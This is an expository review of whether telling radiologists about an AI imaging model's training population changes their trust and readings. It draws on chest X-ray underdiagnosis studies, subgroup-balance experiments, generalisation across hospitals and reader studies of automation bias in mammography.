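# Showing radiologists an AI model's training population: effects on trust and decisions

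## Training populations, documentation and reliance: the terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that interpret medical images learn from the images and records of a particular group of patients, called the training population, and may do worse on other kinds of patients. One proposed safeguard is to tell radiologists who was in the training population. A training-data label is any short statement about that population that a user sees. It is not yet known whether such labels improve the reading of images. No published experiment seems to have shown radiologists a model's training population and then measured their readings, so much of the evidence comes from studies of lay users, other clinicians or other kinds of information.

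Suppose a radiologist opens the chest X-ray of a 19-year-old Hispanic woman with a persistent cough. The hospital's AI program, trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays from Boston, has already labelled the image "no finding", meaning no visible disease. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that patients aged 20 or younger make up 2.2% of that collection and Hispanic patients 6.4%. Models that they trained on it wrongly cleared young, female and Hispanic patients more often than others. The radiologist, who knows none of this, thinks she sees a faint shadow behind the heart and has to decide whether to report it.

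### How a model is trained, tested and moved

Developers train an imaging model on labeled images. In MIMIC-CXR, each image has 14 labels, which software extracted from the radiologists' original reports. The model produces a score for each label, and an algorithm compares the scores with the correct labels and adjusts the model to reduce the error. This process repeats many times over the whole collection. The developers then test the model on patients they held back, called the test set. A threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as healthy. The area under the curve (AUC) is a common summary of performance across all thresholds, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

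The models trained on MIMIC-CXR reached an average AUC of 0.834. That figure covers all patients together, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated an underdiagnosis rate for each subgroup (patients who share a trait). The rate is the share of patients with disease whom the model labels "no finding".

A test set's independence depends on how the developers drew it. If they split one hospital's archive at random, the test patients resemble the training patients, and the labels share the same faults. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) raised this problem with the underdiagnosis study, arguing that a model that has learned a bias from its training data may show no disparity on test data with the same bias. The local population, meaning the patients of the hospital that buys the program, is a third group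 and may resemble neither the training patients nor the test patients. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms found that 81% lost accuracy on external data.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sorted these differences by cause. Population shift is a difference in the patients themselves, prevalence shift is a difference in how common the disease is, and acquisition shift is a difference in scanners or protocols. Annotation shift means that two hospitals would label the same image differently, and manifestation shift means that the same disease looks different in the body. Several of these usually occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze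 breast masses* describes a model that its developers built on patients from Duke and tested elsewhere. Patients at Emory were younger and more often Black, and 27 of 103 cases there were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in the Duke test set. In a third, older collection, 447 of 449 cases were malignant. A label that listed age and race would have covered the demographic differences but not the differences in the share of malignant cases.

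A blind spot is a kind of patient or image on which a model errs more often than it does overall. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally. For a model *f*, a set of labelled images *D* and a performance measure *p*, such as sensitivity, a blind spot is a subset Ψ with *p*(*f*, Ψ) ≪ *p*(*f*, *D* ∖ Ψ) whose images share a feature that a person could name, so a random collection of misread images does not qualify. The feature may belong to the image rather than the patient. For example, some skin-cancer models perform differently on photographs that show a surgeon's pen marks.

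Scarcity in the training data and a blind spot can therefore occur separately. Women supplied nearly 48% of the MIMIC-CXR images, yet the models still underdiagnosed them more than men. Scarcity also doesn't indicate whether a model will miss disease or raise false alarms. The scoping review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* lists a detector, trained on adult CT scans, that found 95.5% of lung nodules in adults and 53.1% in children, whose nodules were about half as wide. In Erdman, Heller and colleagues' *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025), models trained on adult X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart raised more false alarms the younger the child, because a healthy young child's heart fills more of the chest. "Few children in the training data" would be a true label in both cases, but it ought to make a radiologist doubt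 the nodule detector when it finds nothing and the heart models when they flag an enlarged heart.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, quote Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Reliance is what a user does with the system's output, and researchers measure it by whether the user's decisions follow that output. Reliance can differ from trust. For example, a radiologist may have little trust in a program but follow it anyway because the worklist is long.

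Appropriate reliance means following output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance: the error enters the report |
| **Reader overrides it** | Under-reliance: a correct output goes to waste | Appropriate reliance: the reader stops the error |

A change in trust does not necessarily improve decisions. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, suppose a program is right on 90, and a reader who cannot tell its correct output from its errors follows it four times in five. She is right on 74 cases, 72 where she followed correct output and 2 where she overrode an error. If a warning makes her warier of the program in general, so that she follows it only three times in five, she accepts 2 fewer errors but rejects 18 more correct outputs, and is right on only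 58 cases. Visser and colleagues make the same point without figures, noting that lower trust reduces over-reliance but also reduces reliance overall.

Higher trust looks better in this sum, since a reader who always follows is right on 90. But 90 is the program's own score. All 10 of its errors enter the reports, and she might as well not have looked. In a subgroup where the program is wrong more often than right, more trust would even lower her score. What helps is a change confined to the right-hand column. If she still followed four in five of the correct outputs but only two in five of the wrong ones, she would be right on 78. (The count also treats all mistakes as equal, and a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary scan.)

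The table leaves out what the reader would have decided alone. If the radiologist would have called the young woman's X-ray normal in any case, her agreement with "no finding" is not evidence of reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to record an answer before the AI output appears and count how often people switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) builds two measures on the cases in which the first answer and the AI disagree:

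- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user changed to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user held firm.

A useful label would raise the second measure without lowering the first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of this sort. Twenty of them asked participants for an answer before showing the advice, and 20 used novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers. The two-step method is also a poor fit for radiology work in which the AI result is on the screen before the radiologist opens the image, as in the case above. The radiologist gives no first answer in that work, so a study that asks for one changes the task. Researchers can instead compare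 readings with and without the AI.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, over other available evidence. A "no finding" result doesn't draw the reader's attention to anything, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that a missing alert may do as much harm as a wrong one. Some users instead reject advice only because a machine produced it, which researchers call algorithmic aversion. A label about the training population could in principle make a reader more cautious ("2% aged 20 or under") or more confident ("371,858 images").

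### Documents, and when someone reads them

Three documentation formats recur in the debate. A datasheet describes why and how a dataset was collected, who is in it, and what it should not be used for. A model card describes a model's intended use, training and test data, limits, and performance, ideally by subgroup. A model facts label is a one-page model card for clinicians, designed like a drug label.

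A hospital can receive the same information when it buys a program, when it trains its staff, or when a radiologist reads a case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts cover all three in their guiding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The document recommends giving detailed information to people deciding whether to acquire a device, treats training as part of the user interface, and suggests on-screen warnings at risky steps or when an input has certain features. It also describes it as good practice to identify patient groups that are poorly represented in the data.

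A reader's options for dealing with a gap depend on when they read the document. A purchaser can decline the product or test it on local patients first. Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand advise such testing in Brady, Allen and colleagues' *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024). Where a full local test is not feasible, they want purchasers at least to compare local patients with the *test* data, which produced the advertised performance figures. Staff in training can learn a program's limits, but they then have to remember them weeks later when a relevant patient appears. A radiologist at the screen can only treat one output differently. So a document that never changes a reading might still have usefully informed the purchase, and an experiment at the workstation would not detect that.

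### From disclosure to decision

For a label to help at the screen, five things have to happen in order.

| Step | In the case of the 19-year-old | Study that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | The manufacturer states how many young patients were in the training data | Review of product documents |
| Seen | The statement reaches the radiologist and she looks at it | Field observation, software logs, eye tracking |
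| Understood | She grasps what it implies about this output, and what it does not | Comprehension questions, interviews |
| Matched to the patient | She recognises that this patient belongs to the scarce group | Exercise in which readers check cases against a label |
| Changes the decision where the AI is wrong | She overrides a false "no finding" and keeps a true one | Reader study with and without the label |

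The label works only if all five steps succeed. If each step succeeded four times in five, given the ones before it, the label would work in about a third of the cases that needed it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even if every step succeeds, the label doesn't help if the model performs as well on the group that is scarce in its training data as it does on others. Only tests of the model can show whether it does, and those tests don't require radiologists.

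An accurate disclosure can still mislead. For example, 2.2% of MIMIC-CXR images fall in the age band from birth to 20, which could suggest that the collection includes children. But *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which groups a slightly smaller version of the collection into different age bands, lists no images from birth to 18. Even "children" may be too broad a category. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, a commercial program built for adults performed better on children aged 7 to 14 than on those aged 2 to 6.

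Understanding what a training population implies about a model's errors is difficult because there are two error rates. The first is the share of ill patients whom the model clears. The second is the share of cleared patients who are ill, which is the rate a radiologist needs when the model reports "no finding". For example, if 500 of 1,000 older patients are ill, and a model clears 100 of the ill and 400 of the healthy, a "no finding" is wrong 20% of the time. If only 200 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and the model clears 70 of the ill and 640 of the healthy, it misses a larger share of the ill, but a "no finding" is wrong only about 10% of the time. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this reversal in their own data. The second error rate tended to be lower for younger patients than for older ones, and for women than for men, because illness is less common in some groups than in others.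 A radiologist who is correctly told that the training data included few young patients would therefore be mistaken to conclude that a young patient's "no finding" is probably wrong.

Matching a patient to a model's training population requires facts that the image may not supply. Yang and colleagues asked three chest radiologists to judge sex, age and race from 480 X-rays alone. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. The traits therefore have to come from the patient's record, which may not include them and which the radiologist may not open. The woman in the example also belongs to several groups, and a label with a separate line for each does not show which line applies to her. The underdiagnosis rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women, though across the study the smallest combined groups were not consistently the worst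 off.

The last step is the one that matters for patients. Brady and colleagues suggest that purchasers ask, for each kind of error, how likely someone in the workflow is to notice it and then correct it. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge performance across a population. Experience with the program is therefore a poor substitute for outside information, which is the best argument for a label. The label's weakness is that a statement about a population does not identify which individual outputs are wrong.

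Testing this step requires a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under controlled conditions, here with random assignment to see the label or not. The true diagnoses must be known, and the set must include patients from the underrepresented group, in this case young women, on whom the AI is wrong and others on whom it is right. Researchers need the wrong cases to detect a benefit from the label, and the right ones to distinguish clinicians who have learned where the AI fails from those who simply ignore it for young women.

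## Whether training-data composition predicts a model's errors, and what knowing it could add

A label showing that a group is scarce in a model's training data can add only limited information, even when the model errs more often on that group, as an invented example about cancers shows.

### What a true warning could be worth

Suppose that radiologists who read alone find 80% of cancers. With an AI program, they find 95% of the cancers it flags but only 40% of those it misses, because they look less carefully at images the program hasn't flagged. The program misses 10% of cancers in a well-represented group of patients and 30% in an under-represented group. With AI, the radiologists find 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of cancers in the well-represented group. In the under-represented group, they find 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%, slightly less than the 80% they find alone.

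| How radiologists use the AI | Cancers found, well-represented group | Cancers found, under-represented group |
|---|---|---|
| As usual, for everyone | 89.5% | 78.5% |
| Ignore it for the under-represented group only | 89.5% | 80% |
| Ignore it for everyone | 80% | 80% |
| Resist it only where it has missed a cancer | 93.5% | 90.5% |

If radiologists ignored the AI only for the under-represented group, that group would gain 1.5 points. If the label led them to ignore the AI for everyone, the well-represented group would lose 9.5 points. A larger gain, 12 points, would come from ignoring the AI only where it has missed a cancer, but a label does not identify those images.

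A radiologist can see which images the program left unflagged. She could read those from the under-represented group as carefully as she would without AI, which could catch cancers the program missed while keeping the benefit of its flags. This would take more time and cause some false alarms for other patients. If 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer and the program flags 100 images, including 7 of the cancers, the other 3 are among 900 unflagged images, and the remaining 897 are from healthy patients. She would also have to ignore the program's negative result, which may not be possible.

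The example ignores false positives. It also assumes that the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's, so that without the AI she would find 80% of the cancers it misses and 80% of those it detects. In practice, a faint tumour is probably hard for both to detect. If she would find only 60% of the cancers the AI misses unaided, the best result for the under-represented group falls from 90.5% to 84.5%.

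On these figures, if the program misses a share *m* of cancers, radiologists with AI find 95% − 55% × *m*. That equals 80%, the share they find without AI, when *m* is about 27%. If the miss rate is below 27% even in the group the AI serves worst, the AI helps that group too. At a miss rate of 25%, for instance, radiologists who ignored the AI would lower their detection rate by just over one percentage point. A label is therefore useful only if radiologists can tell from it whether a group's miss rate is above or below 27%. A statement such as "4% of training patients were under 30" helps them do that only to the extent that a group's share of the training patients predicts its miss rate.

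### Experiments that changed the mix

Researchers can test whether composition causes errors by changing it and holding the rest of the training fixed. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this for sex in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with labels for 14 diseases, and built training sets of equal size that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. Men and women contributed the same number of images of each disease, so disease frequency could not explain a difference. Over 20 random splits, models trained on one sex did worse on the other. When one sex made up only 25% of the training set, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Models trained on balanced sets did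 about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone. The pattern held in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and with two other network designs.

This remains the best evidence for a training-data label. A radiologist who had read only this paper would have good reason to distrust a model trained on few women.

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) reused the same two collections. Some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184 X-rays, so to stop them dominating the results, the researchers kept one image per patient, choosing one that showed disease where possible. The share of women in the training set still affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but it did not account for the gaps between the sexes. On NIH images, models recognised pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) better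 in men than in women whether the training set was 0%, 50% or 100% female. On CheXpert images, they recognised it better in women. The researchers then trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever collection the model had been trained on. Something about the NIH test images or their labels must have contributed to that gap, and a description of the training patients would not reveal it.

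In a more recent study, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten traits, including sex. They first trained a model on a random part of MIMIC-CXR to recognise pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. For each trait, they then trained it further on 11 sets of equal size, in which a chosen group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Raising a group's share from 0% to 100% improved balanced accuracy on that group by 3.4 points when the groups were frontal and lateral X-rays, and by 2.6 points when they were portable and fixed scanners. The improvement was 0.9 points for age and 0.4 for sex. The change was −0.3 points for race and 0 for a random division of the patients.

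The contrast with Larrazabal and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Alloula and colleagues' model had already been trained on images of both sexes before the experiment began, and it detected only one finding instead of 14. Training from scratch gave the same pattern with larger effects. The effect of a group's share was about twice as steep, on average, when that share was below 10% or above 90%, where the alarming numbers on a label would fall. Sex also mattered more in a small collection of skin-lesion images, where the same procedure gave 5.8 points for sex and 12.9 for the source of the images.

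Alloula and colleagues explain these differences by the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which a network turns an image before it classifies it. If images of ill women land among those of ill men, and images of healthy women among those of healthy men, then what the model learns from men applies to women too, and further images of women add little. They measure how far apart two groups lie by the total variation distance,

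TV(μ, ν) = sup_S |μ(S) − ν(S)|,

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' distributions give to any one region *S* of the representation. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the distance between the groups is at most ε. Take two classifiers, θ′ and θ″, which use the same representation but have learned from different mixes. For either group *a*, their accuracies satisfy

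|Acc_θ′(*a*) − Acc_θ″(*a*)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc_θ′ − Acc_θ″|,

where the last term is the difference in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.01 and equal overall accuracy, no change of mix can move a group's accuracy by more than 2 points. The theorem gives no useful limit for groups that lie far apart, but in the experiments those groups did gain more from extra images. A group's scarcity in the initial training data, by contrast, had almost no correlation (0.06, across 22 groups in MIMIC-CXR) with how much it gained. The quantity that predicts the effect of the mix is thus one that a developer can calculate from inside the model, and a head count of patients does not contain it.

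The pattern extends to foundation models, which learn general features from very large datasets before developers adapt them to a task. Alloula and colleagues adapted two radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the adaptation data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by view or scanner type raised average accuracy across the groups by two or three points.

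*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers trained on the same MIMIC-CXR images to recognise eight kinds of finding. Each was attached to the same version of RAD-DINO, whose own parameters stayed fixed. The most elaborate classifier had the highest AUC on all eight findings (0.855 on pneumonia, against 0.791 for the simplest). It tended to widen the gaps between racial groups on pneumonia, but it narrowed them on lung lesions. A description of the training data would be identical for all three models, so it would not reveal these differences. The study covers only one image collection, and because it reports only AUC, it does not separate missed disease from false alarms.

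### Errors by group in finished models

Most published tests compare a finished model's errors across groups without varying the composition of its training data. A radiologist who sees a label describing that data has to guess at something close to this: how the model's errors differ between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues ran their underdiagnosis analysis on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and a combined set of 707,626 images, so their results allow a rough check of the rule that the smallest group in the training data fares worst.

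| Training collection | Share of women | Sex with more underdiagnosis | Scarcest age group | Most underdiagnosed age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 47.8% | Women | 0–20 (2.2%) | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | 40.6% | Women | 0–20 (0.9%) | 20–40 |
| NIH | 43.5% | Men | Over 80 (1.0%) | Over 80 |
| All three combined | 44.9% | Women | 0–20 (2.4%) | 0–20 |

The rule is right in six of the eight comparisons. That is better than chance, but the combined dataset repeats data from the other three, and the NIH result for patients over 80 rests on very few test images. The failures are also large. In CheXpert, patients aged 20 to 40 supplied 15 times as many images as those under 20 but were underdiagnosed more often. The size of a group's shortfall also predicts little, since women made up a smaller share of the NIH collection than of MIMIC-CXR but did better than men in the NIH data.

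Newer tests disagree. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that performance closely followed the demographics of the training data and was consistently worse for the youngest and oldest patients. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which tests vision-language assistants (models that write text about an image), reports the opposite for race. White patients were the largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR, but none of the baseline models did best on them. The models almost always did best on Black patients, who had fewer than half as many images. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, patients over 65 were by far the largest age group, but the models never did best on them. The scores in *FairLLaVA* grade generated text and do not count missed disease. This may be why its ranking differs from that of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, whose classifiers underdiagnosed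 Black patients in MIMIC-CXR. If so, a label would have to describe the task as well as the patients to support any conclusion.

Groups of similar size can have very different error rates. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR by combining four tasks, four demographic attributes, six training algorithms, 12 settings and three random starts. Patients aged 18 to 40 supplied 13.8% of the images and patients over 80 supplied 15.1%. With standard training, the rates of missed enlarged hearts in these two groups differed by 20 percentage points. Two algorithms designed to remove such differences closed the gap at a similar AUC when trained on the same patients. In Yang and colleagues' 2025 test of a vision-language foundation model, the underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to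 40 also differed by around 20 points, although the collection held 29,209 images of the older women and 25,350 of the younger.

### Models at other hospitals

A label may also name the hospitals where the training patients were treated, and a radiologist might reasonably expect a model to do worse elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images and both together, and kept all the Indiana images for testing.

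| Trained on | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other training site | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | not applicable | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons, models performed significantly worse at other hospitals than at those that supplied their training data. The single-site models did not do significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a real drop could easily have gone undetected.

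The joint model could score well by recognising which hospital an image came from. Its AUC in the table is 0.931, but when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital's patients separately, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, and a network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUC of 0.861.

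To check this explanation, the team built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. In one, 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia. In others, the rate at one hospital was 9 or 99 times the rate at the other, while the overall rate stayed at 5%. Large differences in pneumonia rates between the hospitals improved the model's performance on new patients from those hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana.

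A label for the joint model would have looked better than the labels for the single-site models because it would have listed two hospitals and more patients. That ranking would have matched the results in Indiana, where the joint model had the highest AUC, though the uncertainty is wide. The performance figure, however, would have misled a purchaser. A difference in disease frequency between the sites explained that figure, and a list of ages and sexes would not have shown it.

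A model can also perform better on patients from a hospital it was not trained on. Ridley's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* describes models that Ian Pan's team in Providence trained to separate normal from abnormal X-rays. One model trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.900 on NIH patients and 0.924 at Rhode Island Hospital. A locally trained model reached 0.960, but a Rhode Island radiologist who expected the NIH model to score below 0.900 there would have been wrong.

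Knowing the hospital's name gives little reassurance about a model's performance either. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for COVID-19 on two sets of patients from the same institution. The sets overlapped in time, but the second continued for almost a year longer, to January 2022. The model's AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

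Where performance does fall, the extra errors may be mostly false alarms. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity on external data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. With that pattern, radiologists would have more reason to doubt a model's flags than its clean results, the reverse of the cancer example.

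### Why equal numbers can leave unequal errors

Models trained on balanced data have performed unequally across groups in several kinds of imaging. *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias* (2020) found differences by age and sex in a skin-lesion classifier whose training data were fairly balanced on both. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) cites a model that detected Alzheimer's disease on brain scans more accurately in women than in men, although its training data were balanced by age and sex. The same paper also cites work that supports a link between training-data composition and errors. In that work, a model for outlining the heart on MRI scans performed better for White people, who were the majority in its training data. At least five causes can produce unequal performance from balanced data.

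If label errors are more common in one group, equal numbers of images from each group will not carry equal information. Weng and colleagues note that a widely used labelling program can turn "no change from previous" in a report into "no finding", so a patient with lasting disease counts as healthy. Performance improved considerably when they chose diseased images for patients who had several images, which they take as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that doctors themselves underdiagnose some groups, so the reports behind the labels may already contain the bias.

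Shortcuts are features that appear alongside a disease in training images but aren't part of it. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) shows that models tended to classify patients without a drain as negative, in both the NIH and CheXpert datasets. The models therefore do worst on pneumothorax patients without a drain, many of whom will not have been treated yet. A training set with equal numbers of men and women can still have this problem.

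It is less clear whether models use demographic traits themselves as shortcuts. Yang and colleagues' 2024 study found that models whose internal features revealed a patient's age more clearly also had larger gaps between age groups (a correlation of 0.82 for "no finding"). Gupta and colleagues found no such relation, and the version of their classifier that encoded race most weakly had the largest gaps. Both findings come from examining the internal features of trained models.

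Scanner differences have a similar effect. In the MIMIC-CXR data that Alloula and colleagues used, 35% of the X-rays from portable machines showed an effusion, compared with 11% of those from fixed machines, presumably because staff bring portable machines to patients who are too ill to move. A group that has portable X-rays more often will differ from other groups in both its kind of image and its rate of disease, whatever its share of the total.

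Disease frequency can make error rates differ between groups even without a shortcut of this kind. If few young patients in the training data are ill, a model may learn to give young patients lower scores for disease. With one threshold for everyone, it will then miss more of the young patients who are ill and raise fewer false alarms among those who are healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this trade-off between the two errors, as did Yang and colleagues in their 2025 test. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take it as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, since noise would raise both error rates together. But a single threshold applied to groups with different rates of illness would also be expected to produce it. Adding more young patients to the training data might not remove it if the proportion who are ill stays the same.

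Some images are harder for anyone to read. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) mentions breast tissue, which can cast a shadow over the lower lungs, and dense breasts, in which cancers are harder to see. This is a plausible explanation for differences in a model's errors, but it does not always hold. When Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two fifths of every X-ray to remove the breasts, the gap in model performance between men and women remained.

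These causes can also favour a group that is scarce in the training data. Its images may be similar enough to the majority's for the model to learn from both, its disease may be more advanced and so easier to see, or its labels may be more accurate. A radiologist can't tell which of these applies from the group's percentage of the training data.

### Groups that no label lists

The patients a model performs worst on may not be identifiable by any trait in their records. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues pointed out that a single training label often covers several visually distinct conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, whether near the centre of the lung or near its edge. A model can perform well on the label overall but badly on one of its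 subtypes. The researchers looked for such failures by labelling all the subtypes, inspecting errors for common features, and using an algorithm to group similar images. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

More recent work starts from the same difficulty. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on 178,684 images with unusually detailed records. It found only slight differences between recorded subgroups (sensitivity was 0.48 for men and 0.47 overall). It then searched the model's internal features for groups that the records did not define. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise argues that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the traits that developers have recorded.

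Such searches can miss some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that subtle differences in how a machine acquires an image can lower performance without being detected by the usual checks for unfamiliar data. Grouping images by the model's own features may not find these differences either, because the network learns during training to ignore such variation. Neither a demographic label nor a table of results by demographic group would help identify these failures.

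### Composition compared with measured performance

For groups that do appear in the records, a developer can measure sensitivity and specificity directly. In the cancer example, a radiologist who sees a measured miss rate of 30% knows that this group is past the break-even point of 27% and that the errors are misses, not false alarms. She could conclude neither from knowing that the group made up 4% of the training patients. Composition is an indirect signal of error because it can change the error rates only through the model's representation, and the rates also depend on the training method, the labels, the scanners and the frequency of disease.

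A group that is scarce in the training data is usually scarce in the test data as well, which makes its measured error rate imprecise. If a program misses 6 of 20 cancers in a group, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 12% to 54%. If it misses 150 of 500, the interval runs from 26% to 34%, which still includes the break-even point. A measured rate for a small group may therefore be almost as uninformative as a head count of that group in the training data, though it looks more precise. Reporting the confidence interval at least shows how uncertain the rate is.

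The other weakness is that a gap measured in one place may not appear in another. Yang and colleagues (2024) tested their models on outside datasets and found that overall performance carried over well, but small gaps between groups did not always. The correlation between gaps in the original data and gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and combined groups of sex and race. In the latter case, the models that looked fairest on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and trait, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one.

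The preprint of that study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), examines one model in detail. On CheXpert, the dataset it was trained on, the model wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, creating a gap of 3.2 points. A radiologist in Boston would not have foreseen this gap from the 40.7% share of women in CheXpert or the nearly equal error rates measured there. She could have found it in results from her own hospital, and Pan's team recommended a trial period in which a hospital runs a new program in the background on local patients before anyone relies on it.

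Such a trial takes time, and a small hospital may wait years for enough cases in a small group. Composition is most useful where error rates cannot be measured, or can be measured only very poorly, especially when a group is missing from the data. If a collection contains no children, a test on held-out patients from it cannot produce a miss rate for children, so the radiologist needs to know that they are absent. The steeper effects that Alloula and colleagues found at the extremes of composition support this. If a group makes up 0% or 1% of the training data, a radiologist has reason to ask for test results on that group, whereas the difference between 40% and 48% women has so far predicted very little.

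## Reader experiments on following wrong AI output

In experiments, radiologists have accepted many wrong AI outputs. A label describing the model's training population can prevent only errors of this kind. Radiologists have also rejected correct outputs, and a label could lead them to do so more often.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The largest reported effect comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 27 radiologists were asked to assign 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system, though no such system existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the supposed system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were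 wrong.

| Readers | Number | Average experience with mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made no significant difference to readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got most cases wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* adds that the inexperienced group rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two.

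The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers overstates the harm of wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison without AI, so the two effects can't be separated. For example, if these readers would have been right on 55% of cases without AI, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 35.

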